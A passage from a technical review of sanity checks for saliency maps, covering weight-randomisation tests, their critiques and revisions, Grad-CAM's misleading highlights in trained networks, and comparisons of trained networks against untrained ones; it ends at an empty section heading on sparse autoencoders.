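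They measured the similarity between maps with Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the two sets of ranks. They calculated it once on signed values and once on absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM, which compares two maps window by window, and a correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all the scores were within 0.002 of zero.

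The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any of the networks or datasets, and it made almost no difference which single layer was random. For example, an Inception v4 network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights, so a doctor could not use the map to find out which bones the trained network relied on.

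For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the similarity measures disagreed. The maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG measures all reflected this similarity to the trained network's maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

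### Training on random labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of two trained networks, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They trained one network on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained the second network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which a network can do only by memorising the images. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing.

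The plain gradient again changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Because both networks are trained, this test comes closer to isolating what a network learned about the labels. But two networks trained on the true labels from different starting weights would also give somewhat different maps. Measuring that difference would show how much the maps change even when the labels stay the same. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method could pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

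### Signs and shared black pixels

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and learned weights produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection in *A Note about*, a reply named after that paper. They argued that for integrated gradients on MNIST, the finding came from two choices in the analysis.

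One choice was to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero in any network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. If a fraction f of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated positive numbers, a short calculation gives a correlation of

3f / (3f + (1 − f)²)

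If two maps are zero wherever the image is black and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their rank correlation is 0.86 when half of the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. The workshop paper found correlations of nearly 1, which the black pixels alone could produce.

The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. When they took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it fell sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to multiplying by the input, because multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.42.

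They also drew the positive and negative scores separately. As more layers became random, parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative, and scores that had covered whole strokes broke into fragments. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, although rescaling for display hides this.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, reports both signed and unsigned correlations, so the two sides now largely agree on the facts. The signed correlations show that integrated gradients respond to the weights, but not that the response is informative, since multiplying the image by fresh random numbers would also bring the signed correlation to zero. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy. They also agree that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and an unsigned picture still shows the digit.

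### How much depends on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that trained and untrained networks could produce similar maps on MNIST even if the saliency method were perfect. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may highlight it too because nothing else in the image is bright. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, since its photographs often show a single centred object.

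They describe the problem with a causal diagram in which the task influences both the images and the trained weights, which in turn determine the map. To correct for this, they average the effect of training over several tasks:

Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is its map for an untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that the image belongs to task t. The original test is the case with only one natural task.

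Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, which is arguably too strong a term. A confounder would have to influence whether the experimenter uses trained or random weights, and the experimenter chooses that freely. But the task can still change how much training affects the maps, so a result from MNIST may not hold for other tasks.

They designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's map. For one task, they randomly chose half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones. Even on a complete digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from an untrained network's.

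In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and a second to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For the same picture, the first network's maps highlighted the shape and the second network's maps highlighted the digit, with both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

They also joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one picture in each pair determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77% accurate, and its maps highlighted only the espresso. A ResNet-18 with random weights highlighted both pictures, as did one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

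These examples refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights, but they are compatible with the original results. Sixt and colleagues' analysis suggested that the last layers can make whole regions of a guided backpropagation map stronger or weaker without changing the fine detail. A trained network can therefore suppress one region when an image has two objects in different places, but there is little to suppress when it has a single centred object. Guided backpropagation may thus show which of two objects a network used, but not which part of one object it used.

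Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, a practice the test was meant to replace. They also point out that both methods pass the test on the new tasks, so it may be too weak to distinguish between them.

The type of data matters too. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran cascading randomisation on an Inception network and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. On images, the maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was about half that of the maps made with it, in which the picture remained visible.

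On text, both versions changed completely, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so the size of the inputs has little effect on the result. Integrated gradients therefore pass the test on text and fail it on images because of how the scores are combined, not because of what either network learned. The failure on images also depends on measuring similarity with SSIM, since the rank correlation was near zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplication by the input.

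### Why noisy maps score well

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should change when the network does, but they object to treating a larger change as a sign of a better method.

Part of the problem is the measure. For windows at the same place in two maps A and B, SSIM contains the product

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

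where μ_A and μ_B are the averages in the two windows, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that if the covariance cannot be negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when it is zero, and is then at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

For maps with values from 0 to 1, the SSIM constant C₂ is usually 0.0009. If two windows have equal averages and both have a variance of 0.01, their SSIM is 0.52 when their correlation is 0.5 and 0.04 when they are uncorrelated. The test counts low similarity as good, so a program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score.

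Rank correlation and mean squared difference have the same weakness. After rescaling each map so that its average squared value is 1, two unrelated maps with an average of zero have a mean squared difference of 2. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value. Two meaningful but unrelated maps would also differ by 2, so this value alone doesn't prove that the maps are noise.

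The same network and image always give the same gradient map. But the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so they could change a lot after a modification that hardly affects what the network does. Comparing maps from trained and untrained networks cannot distinguish this instability from a useful dependence on what the network learned.

SSIM can also make smooth maps look more similar than they are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, in the same cluster as those for guided backpropagation. This is probably because software enlarges a Grad-CAM map from a small grid. Within a window 5 pixels wide, the enlarged map is almost flat, so both variances are tiny compared with C₂ and the second factor is close to 1 whatever the map shows.

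### What stays the same when only the top layers are random

Many of the networks produced by cascading randomisation are only partly random, and Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a good map should keep some of its structure in them.

The output of the lower layers may not depend on every part of the image. Let φ be the layers that keep their learned weights and g the random layers above them, so that the network computes g(φ(x)). A pixel that does not affect φ(x) cannot affect the network's output, whatever g is, so a faithful map must score it zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a lake, grass and skin remained unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained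 visible.

Skip connections preserve part of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their earlier values. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection barely changed. The part that came through the random layer changed, but it was weaker, so the whole map looked much the same. If the output hardly changes, a large change in the map would be misleading.

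The third reason applies to ReLU networks without skip connections too. Suppose a unit receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, with every large one at least K times every small one, and its weights are redrawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. If the total contribution of the large activations is positive, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

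½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L))

The theorem states this as an equality, but its proof gives an upper bound, which is enough for the argument. With equally many large and small activations, the bound is 15% for K = 2 and 3% for K = 10. With ten times as many small activations as large ones, the bound for K = 10 rises to 10%. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 images and found them low. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the map even after the layers above them are randomized.

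The theorem covers a single unit, and the evidence that whole networks behave this way is experimental. The theorem also concerns the size of the contributions rather than their sign, since the total from the large activations is negative half the time. This fits the result for integrated gradients, where randomisation preserved the unsigned map but not the signs.

None of the three arguments explains the result for guided backpropagation at the end of the cascade, when every layer is random. With no learned features left, the theorem applies only to the pixels and implies that bright pixels tend to contribute most. The explanation from the earlier section, that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the image, still holds here.

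*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings and uses the test only as a complementary check. But it randomises the last three layers of a VGG16, which leaves all the convolutional features intact and so limits how much a faithful map can change.

### Occlusion as a rival criterion

Occlusion tests change the image instead of the network. If a map shows what the network uses, covering the regions it scores highest should lower the network's confidence quickly. Binder and colleagues tested three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring squares of each image, one after another, with the same squares from a blurred copy. The squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide.

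Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass it. The conference version, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), is milder and warns against overinterpreting the test as a "primary criterion".

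Occlusion has the advantage of testing the network that people use rather than a half-randomised one. But it produces unnatural images, and the results depend on what covers the squares. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) mentions earlier work that found measures of this kind unreliable.

Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation for a reason unrelated to the weights. Blurring changes textured squares a lot and flat ones very little, so any map that highlights texture will select squares that blurring changes a lot. An edge detector might therefore score well without using the network. Binder and colleagues' comparison included only gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and LRP, so an edge detector would be a useful control. Without that control, their result shows that guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to the network, but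 not that it does so by using what the network learned.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two replacements, which they first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). They also recommend dividing each map by the square root of its average squared value instead of rescaling it by its minimum and maximum, which depend on a few extreme pixels.

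The first replacement, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. For both the original and the randomised network, it averages the maps from 50 copies of the image, each with slight random noise added. It also randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards, so that the learned features disappear first.

Hedström and colleagues tried this with seven methods on ImageNet. SSIM rose strongly for the plain gradient and similar methods, so their maps were less sensitive to the weights than they had seemed. It hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. Noise therefore caused part of the gap, as Binder and colleagues had argued, but removing it this way closed only about a tenth of the gap. Using up to 300 noisy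 copies made little further difference.

The second replacement, Efficient MPRT, no longer compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The entropy is high if the values are spread evenly over many bins and zero if they all fall into one. The score is the relative increase in entropy from the trained network to the fully random one, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained, and a higher score is better. Fresh noise no longer does well, because its entropy is about the same both times and its score is close to zero.

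This solves one problem, but entropy does not depend on where the values are, so a map whose highlight moved from a dog to the sky could score zero. The test also assumes that a random network should give a more complex map. As an earlier section showed, Grad-CAM often gives a blank map for an untrained network. A blank map has zero entropy, so it scores −1, the lowest possible, even though it is completely different from the trained network's map.

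Both the original test and its variants remain in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up versions of the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study on satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT with a test of class dependence that measures the SSIM between the maps for two classes.

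### Results from 2026

How similar the maps appear depends heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised a vision transformer with a built-in heatmap. The cosine similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But their top 10% of patches had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated maps whose values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

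*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar disagreement for LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that divide the image into patches of similar pixels and score each patch. After a VGG-16 and a vision transformer were randomised, the rank correlation was low, but the HOG correlation stayed at about 0.86 because the outlines of the patches come from the image. With a fully random ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the patches, and the maps were blank. The paper sets the similarity of blank maps to zero by convention, so they count as completely changed.

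*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. The method's maps can resemble those of an edge detector, but on 100 ImageNet images, the maps from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of only 0.28. The regions selected by the two sets of maps shared about 4% of their combined area. That 4% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the regions, because two unrelated regions that each cover 8% of the image would overlap by about as much.

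*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a trained weather-forecasting model and to versions with weights from five random seeds. It compared the maps with each other and with the model's input. The second comparison is useful for any method that multiplies by the input, because it directly measures how much of a map is copied from the input.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, May 2026) compared two trained ResNet-50s to see whether more training makes maps depend more on the weights. One was trained from scratch on greyscale photographs of pets, and the other was trained on ImageNet first. The study randomised ten randomly chosen layers in each network and measured degradation, defined as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. The table shows averages over three runs with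 32 images each. GradientSHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that uses random baselines, and feature permutation swaps patches between images and measures how the output changes.

| Degradation after randomising ten layers | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.90 |
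| Feature permutation | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Every method's maps changed more in the pretrained network. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining strengthens the link between maps and learned weights. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here too, since noisier gradients in the pretrained network would also make the maps change more. Noisier gradients are less likely to explain the larger change for Grad-CAM and feature permutation, whose maps are much coarser. The results also suggest that skip connections preserve a map only when few layers are random, because randomizing ten layers removed nearly all the correlation in the pretrained ResNet-50.

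Maps that depended more strongly on the weights were not reliably better at locating the object. For each map, Cedro and Chlebus took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the animal's outline contained and measured what share fell inside the outline. Pretraining raised this share from 37% to 46% for Grad-CAM, but only from 33% to 37% for the plain gradient and from 34% to 36% for integrated gradients. Choosing pixels at random would give about 30%.

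Across three datasets and two kinds of network, they made 60 comparisons using this and a second localisation score. Pretraining did better in 15, training from scratch did at least as well in another 15, and the remaining 30 showed no significant difference. But for the ResNet-50 alone, pretraining did better in eight of the twelve significant comparisons. Eleven of the fifteen results against pretraining come from a DenseNet pretrained on chest X-rays, including seven on datasets where that network never converged.

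## How much of this survives training?

Training changes a network's heatmaps a great deal, but Grad-CAM can still highlight areas that cannot affect the logit, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in a network trained on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation also still copies much of the image after training. The random pattern in a network's map before training mostly disappears, and networks that start from identical weights can end up with clearly different gradient maps.

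### Do the weights stay near their starting values?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing proofs that, in certain regimes, a network's weights stay close to their initial values throughout training. If the weights barely move, results about random weights might still roughly hold for the trained network.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explain when this happens. Near the initial weights w₀, a linear function approximates the network's output h(w):

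h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

Dh(w₀) contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. Early in training, every network stays close to the linear approximation based on these derivatives. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy if the network stays close to this approximation until the end.

Laziness depends on the scale of the output. If we multiply the output by a large number α, training can correct it with a tiny change in the weights, which hardly alters the slopes. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for a network whose output starts at zero, the distance the weights move in a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Very wide networks with standard initialisation also become lazy, because each of their many weights has to move only a little.

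To find out whether useful networks train this way, they made a VGG-11 eight times wider and a ResNet-18 seven times wider. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, both normally and with α = 10⁷.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Normal training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than a linear method with fixed random features, which had already reached 84.2%. They also classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so part of the gap comes from an optimisation problem that is hard to solve numerically. In other work, a lazy network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks become lazy as their width grows without limit, but conclude that the networks that perform well are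 far from that limit.

Training may change the heatmap a lot even if the weights stay close to their initial values, because small changes in the same direction add up while the random initial weights largely cancel. Suppose 10,000 filters each have an activation of 1 at some position, and their readout weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The CAM value at that position then has a standard deviation of 1 across networks and is positive in half of them. If training raises every readout weight by 0.0002, which is 2% of its typical size, the CAM value rises by 2 and is positive in 98% of networks.

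With global average pooling, the average of a CAM equals its logit (apart from any bias), so training that raises the logit by 10 also raises the CAM's average by 10, however little each weight moves. The activation maps, however, stay almost the same in lazy training, so SCDA, which adds them up, would give nearly the same map as before training. The near-initialisation argument therefore works better for SCDA than for Grad-CAM.

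### A trained network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested a trained network. They removed the last max-pooling layer from a VGG16, so its final 14 × 14 activation maps fed into three fully connected layers. In the first of these layers, they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of the maps at zero, then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

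This prevents the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, from affecting any logit. The correct class was among the network's five highest logits for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. It had the highest logit for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to ImageNet photographs being centred, so the visible part usually shows enough of the object.

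They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per kind of animal. Each image shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 generate pictures of one animal stacked on another, and cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the unseen part.

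For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the unseen part by the norm of the whole map.

| Share of the map's norm in the unseen area | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

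On this measure, a uniform map would score √(54/224), or 49%, although only 24% of its area is unseen. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is less than half the uniform map's score and corresponds to about 5% of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlights the visible part, but it also gives clearly positive scores to an animal that cannot influence the network's answer. EigenCAM does no better than a uniform map. It shows the main pattern in the activation maps and ignores the readout, so it does not reflect the block.

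ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients. AblationCAM removes one activation map at a time and measures how much the logit falls. Both methods fail because, like Grad-CAM, they give each activation map a single weight. If a filter responds to animals and the network uses its response in the upper part of the image, the filter's map gets a positive weight everywhere. This happens whether or not the network's weights are close to their initial values, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the failure than the near-initialisation argument.

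The experiment does not test whether a trained network's Grad-CAM map still follows the image's brightness, as the expected map of an untrained network does. The main results also include only the trained network with the block. Measuring the same network before training would show whether training reduces the share of the map in the unseen area.

### Why HiResCAM hides too much

HiResCAM does not highlight the area that cannot affect the network's output here, for the same reason as in an untrained network. But its map is blank over the bottom 136 rows of the image, or 61% of the area, even though 82 of those rows can affect the output.

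This happens because each activation depends on more pixels than the software draws it over. The activation maps have 14 rows, so software draws each activation over a square 16 pixels wide, but in a VGG16 each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a window of 196 × 196 pixels. The readout uses no activations below the fifth row. Software draws that row over pixel rows 65 to 80, and smoothing spreads it down to row 88, but its windows reach down to row 170. Pixels in rows 89 to 170 can therefore change the logit without appearing in the HiResCAM map.

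A pixel near the edge of a window is connected to the activation by fewer paths than one at the centre, so it usually has less influence. The blank area probably contains important pixels just below row 88 and nearly irrelevant ones near row 170.

The large windows also affect how we should read the Grad-CAM results. Software draws the bottom row of activations over the unseen animal, but their windows start at pixel row 119, so about half the pixels they cover are in the visible area. A bright patch over the unseen animal may therefore be partly a response to the visible animal above it. The patch is still misleading, since the pixels beneath it cannot affect the logit.

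The measured share may understate the problem. The logit does not depend on the bottom nine rows of the activation maps, but the score includes only what appears in the lowest 54 pixel rows, which cover about three and a half activation rows.

### Which readouts allow the failure

Grad-CAM can highlight an area the network doesn't use only if the readout treats positions differently. VGG's readout does, because its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position of every activation map. With global average pooling, the readout cannot use one part of an activation map without the rest. This failure is therefore impossible at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet.

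Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their theorem's assumption of a single linear layer by pointing out that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But in a ResNet, that layer comes after global average pooling, so the theorem's conclusion about unseen areas does not apply to ResNets.

The failure could return if Grad-CAM is applied to an earlier layer, which its inventors allow. The slopes there generally vary with position, even in a ResNet, because later ReLUs are active in some places and inactive in others.

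Grad-CAM can also be inaccurate in trained networks that have no blocked area. Draelos and Carin fine-tuned versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Both networks ended in a single linear layer, so each position's contribution to the logit was known exactly. Grad-CAM differed from these contributions for every kind of object. In the ResNet, the average Euclidean distance between the two ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

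Draelos and Carin then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, with five workers judging each pair. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight larger 14% of the time. The Grad-CAM maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, even though they describe the network less accurately. In the ResNet, their average overlap with the objects was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

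This could matter in medicine. In examples from a network trained on chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Training only some of the layers

Nie and colleagues built partly trained versions of VGG-16 to find out which layers make a trained network's guided backpropagation map differ from an untrained one's. They loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. With only the first convolutional layer trained, the map of a tabby cat still showed most of the photograph. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Loading the trained weights into the fully connected layers as well made almost no further difference.

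In their explanation, trained filters are much less varied than random ones, and those in the first layer mostly detect edges. A flat image patch may activate hardly any of them, so guided backpropagation would copy little of it. Later convolutional layers remove other kinds of patches in the same way.

Nie and colleagues also tried the reverse, loading all the trained weights except those of one layer. The map was blurry when the first convolutional layer was random. It was sharp but showed much of the background when a middle layer was random, and sharp without the background when a late one was. Judging the maps by eye, they conclude that earlier convolutional layers have more influence on the map. However, Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no difference when they randomised single layers of Inception v3, so this may depend on the network.

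Their explanation for the small effect of the fully connected layers is less convincing. They plotted the weights of two units in the first of these layers, found nearly identical histograms, and concluded that any two units pass almost the same signal back to the image. But two unrelated sets of random numbers can have identical histograms. A better explanation is that different starting signals converge on their way back through the network, as Sixt and colleagues found.

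The trained convolutional layers therefore determine which parts of the photograph guided backpropagation copies, but the class still has little effect on the map. In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

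### Traces of the random start

If training preserved the random pattern of the initial map, networks with different initial weights would have different maps even after learning the same task. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much the maps of trained networks differ. They trained groups of 30 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they averaged the maps in a group and divided the norm of this average by the norm of the per-pixel standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means the differences between the maps are larger than what they have in common.

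| Ratio of shared map to variation | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

The one-layer model roughly predicts the ratio before training. The plain gradient of an untrained network averages to zero, so 30 networks would give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, by chance. The trained networks' gradients therefore share a pattern, though it is weaker than the variation between them. For Grad-CAM with the final ReLU, the untrained ratio is about 0.7 because the expected map is positive. Training raises this ratio substantially at the last layer, but the VGG19's map at an earlier layer is hardly more consistent than the model predicts for random weights.

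The variation behind a low ratio may come from the initial weights or from other random choices in training, such as the order of the images. When Woerl and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from identical initial weights, the plain gradient's ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. If the map stayed close to its initial form during training, networks with the same initial weights would have almost the same map, and the ratio would be far higher. The initial weights account for only about an eighth of the variance, according to a rough calculation from these two values.

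The differences between trained networks can be large enough to change what a viewer concludes. For a photograph of a golf ball, which Woerl and colleagues chose as a striking case, one network's gradient highlighted an area that hardly overlapped with the one highlighted in the average map. In their experiments on Fashion MNIST, gradients were more consistent in wider networks and less consistent in deeper ones.

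For each activation map, the average readout weight across classes can stay exactly at its initial random value throughout training. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, pushes the correct class's logit up by as much as it pushes all the others down in total, so the changes to that map's readout weights sum to zero across classes. This holds for gradient descent with or without momentum, but weight decay shrinks the average, and optimisers such as Adam can change it.

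The surviving average adds the same random map to the CAM of every class. This doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, which stay the same when all logits shift by the same amount. The map's typical size is 71% of that of a CAM with entirely random readout weights when there are two classes, but only 3% when there are 1,000, so it matters mainly for networks with few classes. Subtracting the average CAM over all classes from each CAM removes it.

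### Maps during training

Few studies seem to have tracked heatmaps through early training, and none of the available ones show how an image classifier's maps change step by step from random initialization.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) come closest to answering this question in *COSE*. They object that nobody would use a network whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, so they saved networks at several points during training instead. They then used SSIM to measure how similar each saved network's maps were to those of the final network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, similarity increased as accuracy rose.

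The networks in this experiment were pretrained on ImageNet, so even the earliest maps did not come from an untrained network. Accuracy and similarity to the final network would also both tend to rise during training, so the correlation does not show that the maps reflect accuracy in particular. Daroya and colleagues also give an SSIM formula with a constant of 0.03 instead of the usual 0.0009. With that constant, two uncorrelated windows with the same mean and a variance of 0.01 each would score 0.60 instead of 0.04, so smooth maps would score as similar even if they highlighted different places.

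The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* shows the transition from noise to structure, but for curves from number theory instead of photographs. It averages the gradients over all the test curves that the network assigns to a class. By the fourth pass through the training data, the maps for the two classes were smooth, and each was almost the negative of the other. A leftover from the initial readout would appear with the same sign in both maps, so by then it must have been small compared with what the network had learned.

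*MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) trains a network to outline tumours in brain scans and measures how sensitive the network's error is to the scan as training proceeds. At each training step, it sums the absolute values of the gradient over the whole input and adds the result to a running total. Because the sum covers all pixels, it cannot show whether the gradient has moved from the background to the tumour.

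## How should an untrained network be used to judge an explanation?

Untrained networks are most useful as a group for comparison. A researcher can score the heatmaps of the trained network and 99 untrained networks in the same way, then count how many untrained networks score at least as well as the trained one. If almost none do, the trained network's heatmap depends on something the network learned. The heatmap may still be wrong about what the network used to make its prediction, and how much that matters depends on what the heatmap is for.

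### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

This way of testing explanations comes from a position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025), named after a neuroscience demonstration. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions. Some places looked significant by chance because the analysis tested a great many without correcting for the number of tests.

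Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for cases where an analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these false findings, but not those that arise because a random network passes on information from its input, as random convolutional networks do with photographs. These effects are much larger than chance would produce, so their paper proposes comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with chance.

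One study used untrained networks to judge probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 BERTs with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

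A third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better.

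A layer that fails the comparison with an untrained network may still contain the information, because the comparison measures what training adds. For example, much of the information a probe uses to identify parts of speech is already in the words, and random layers preserve it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

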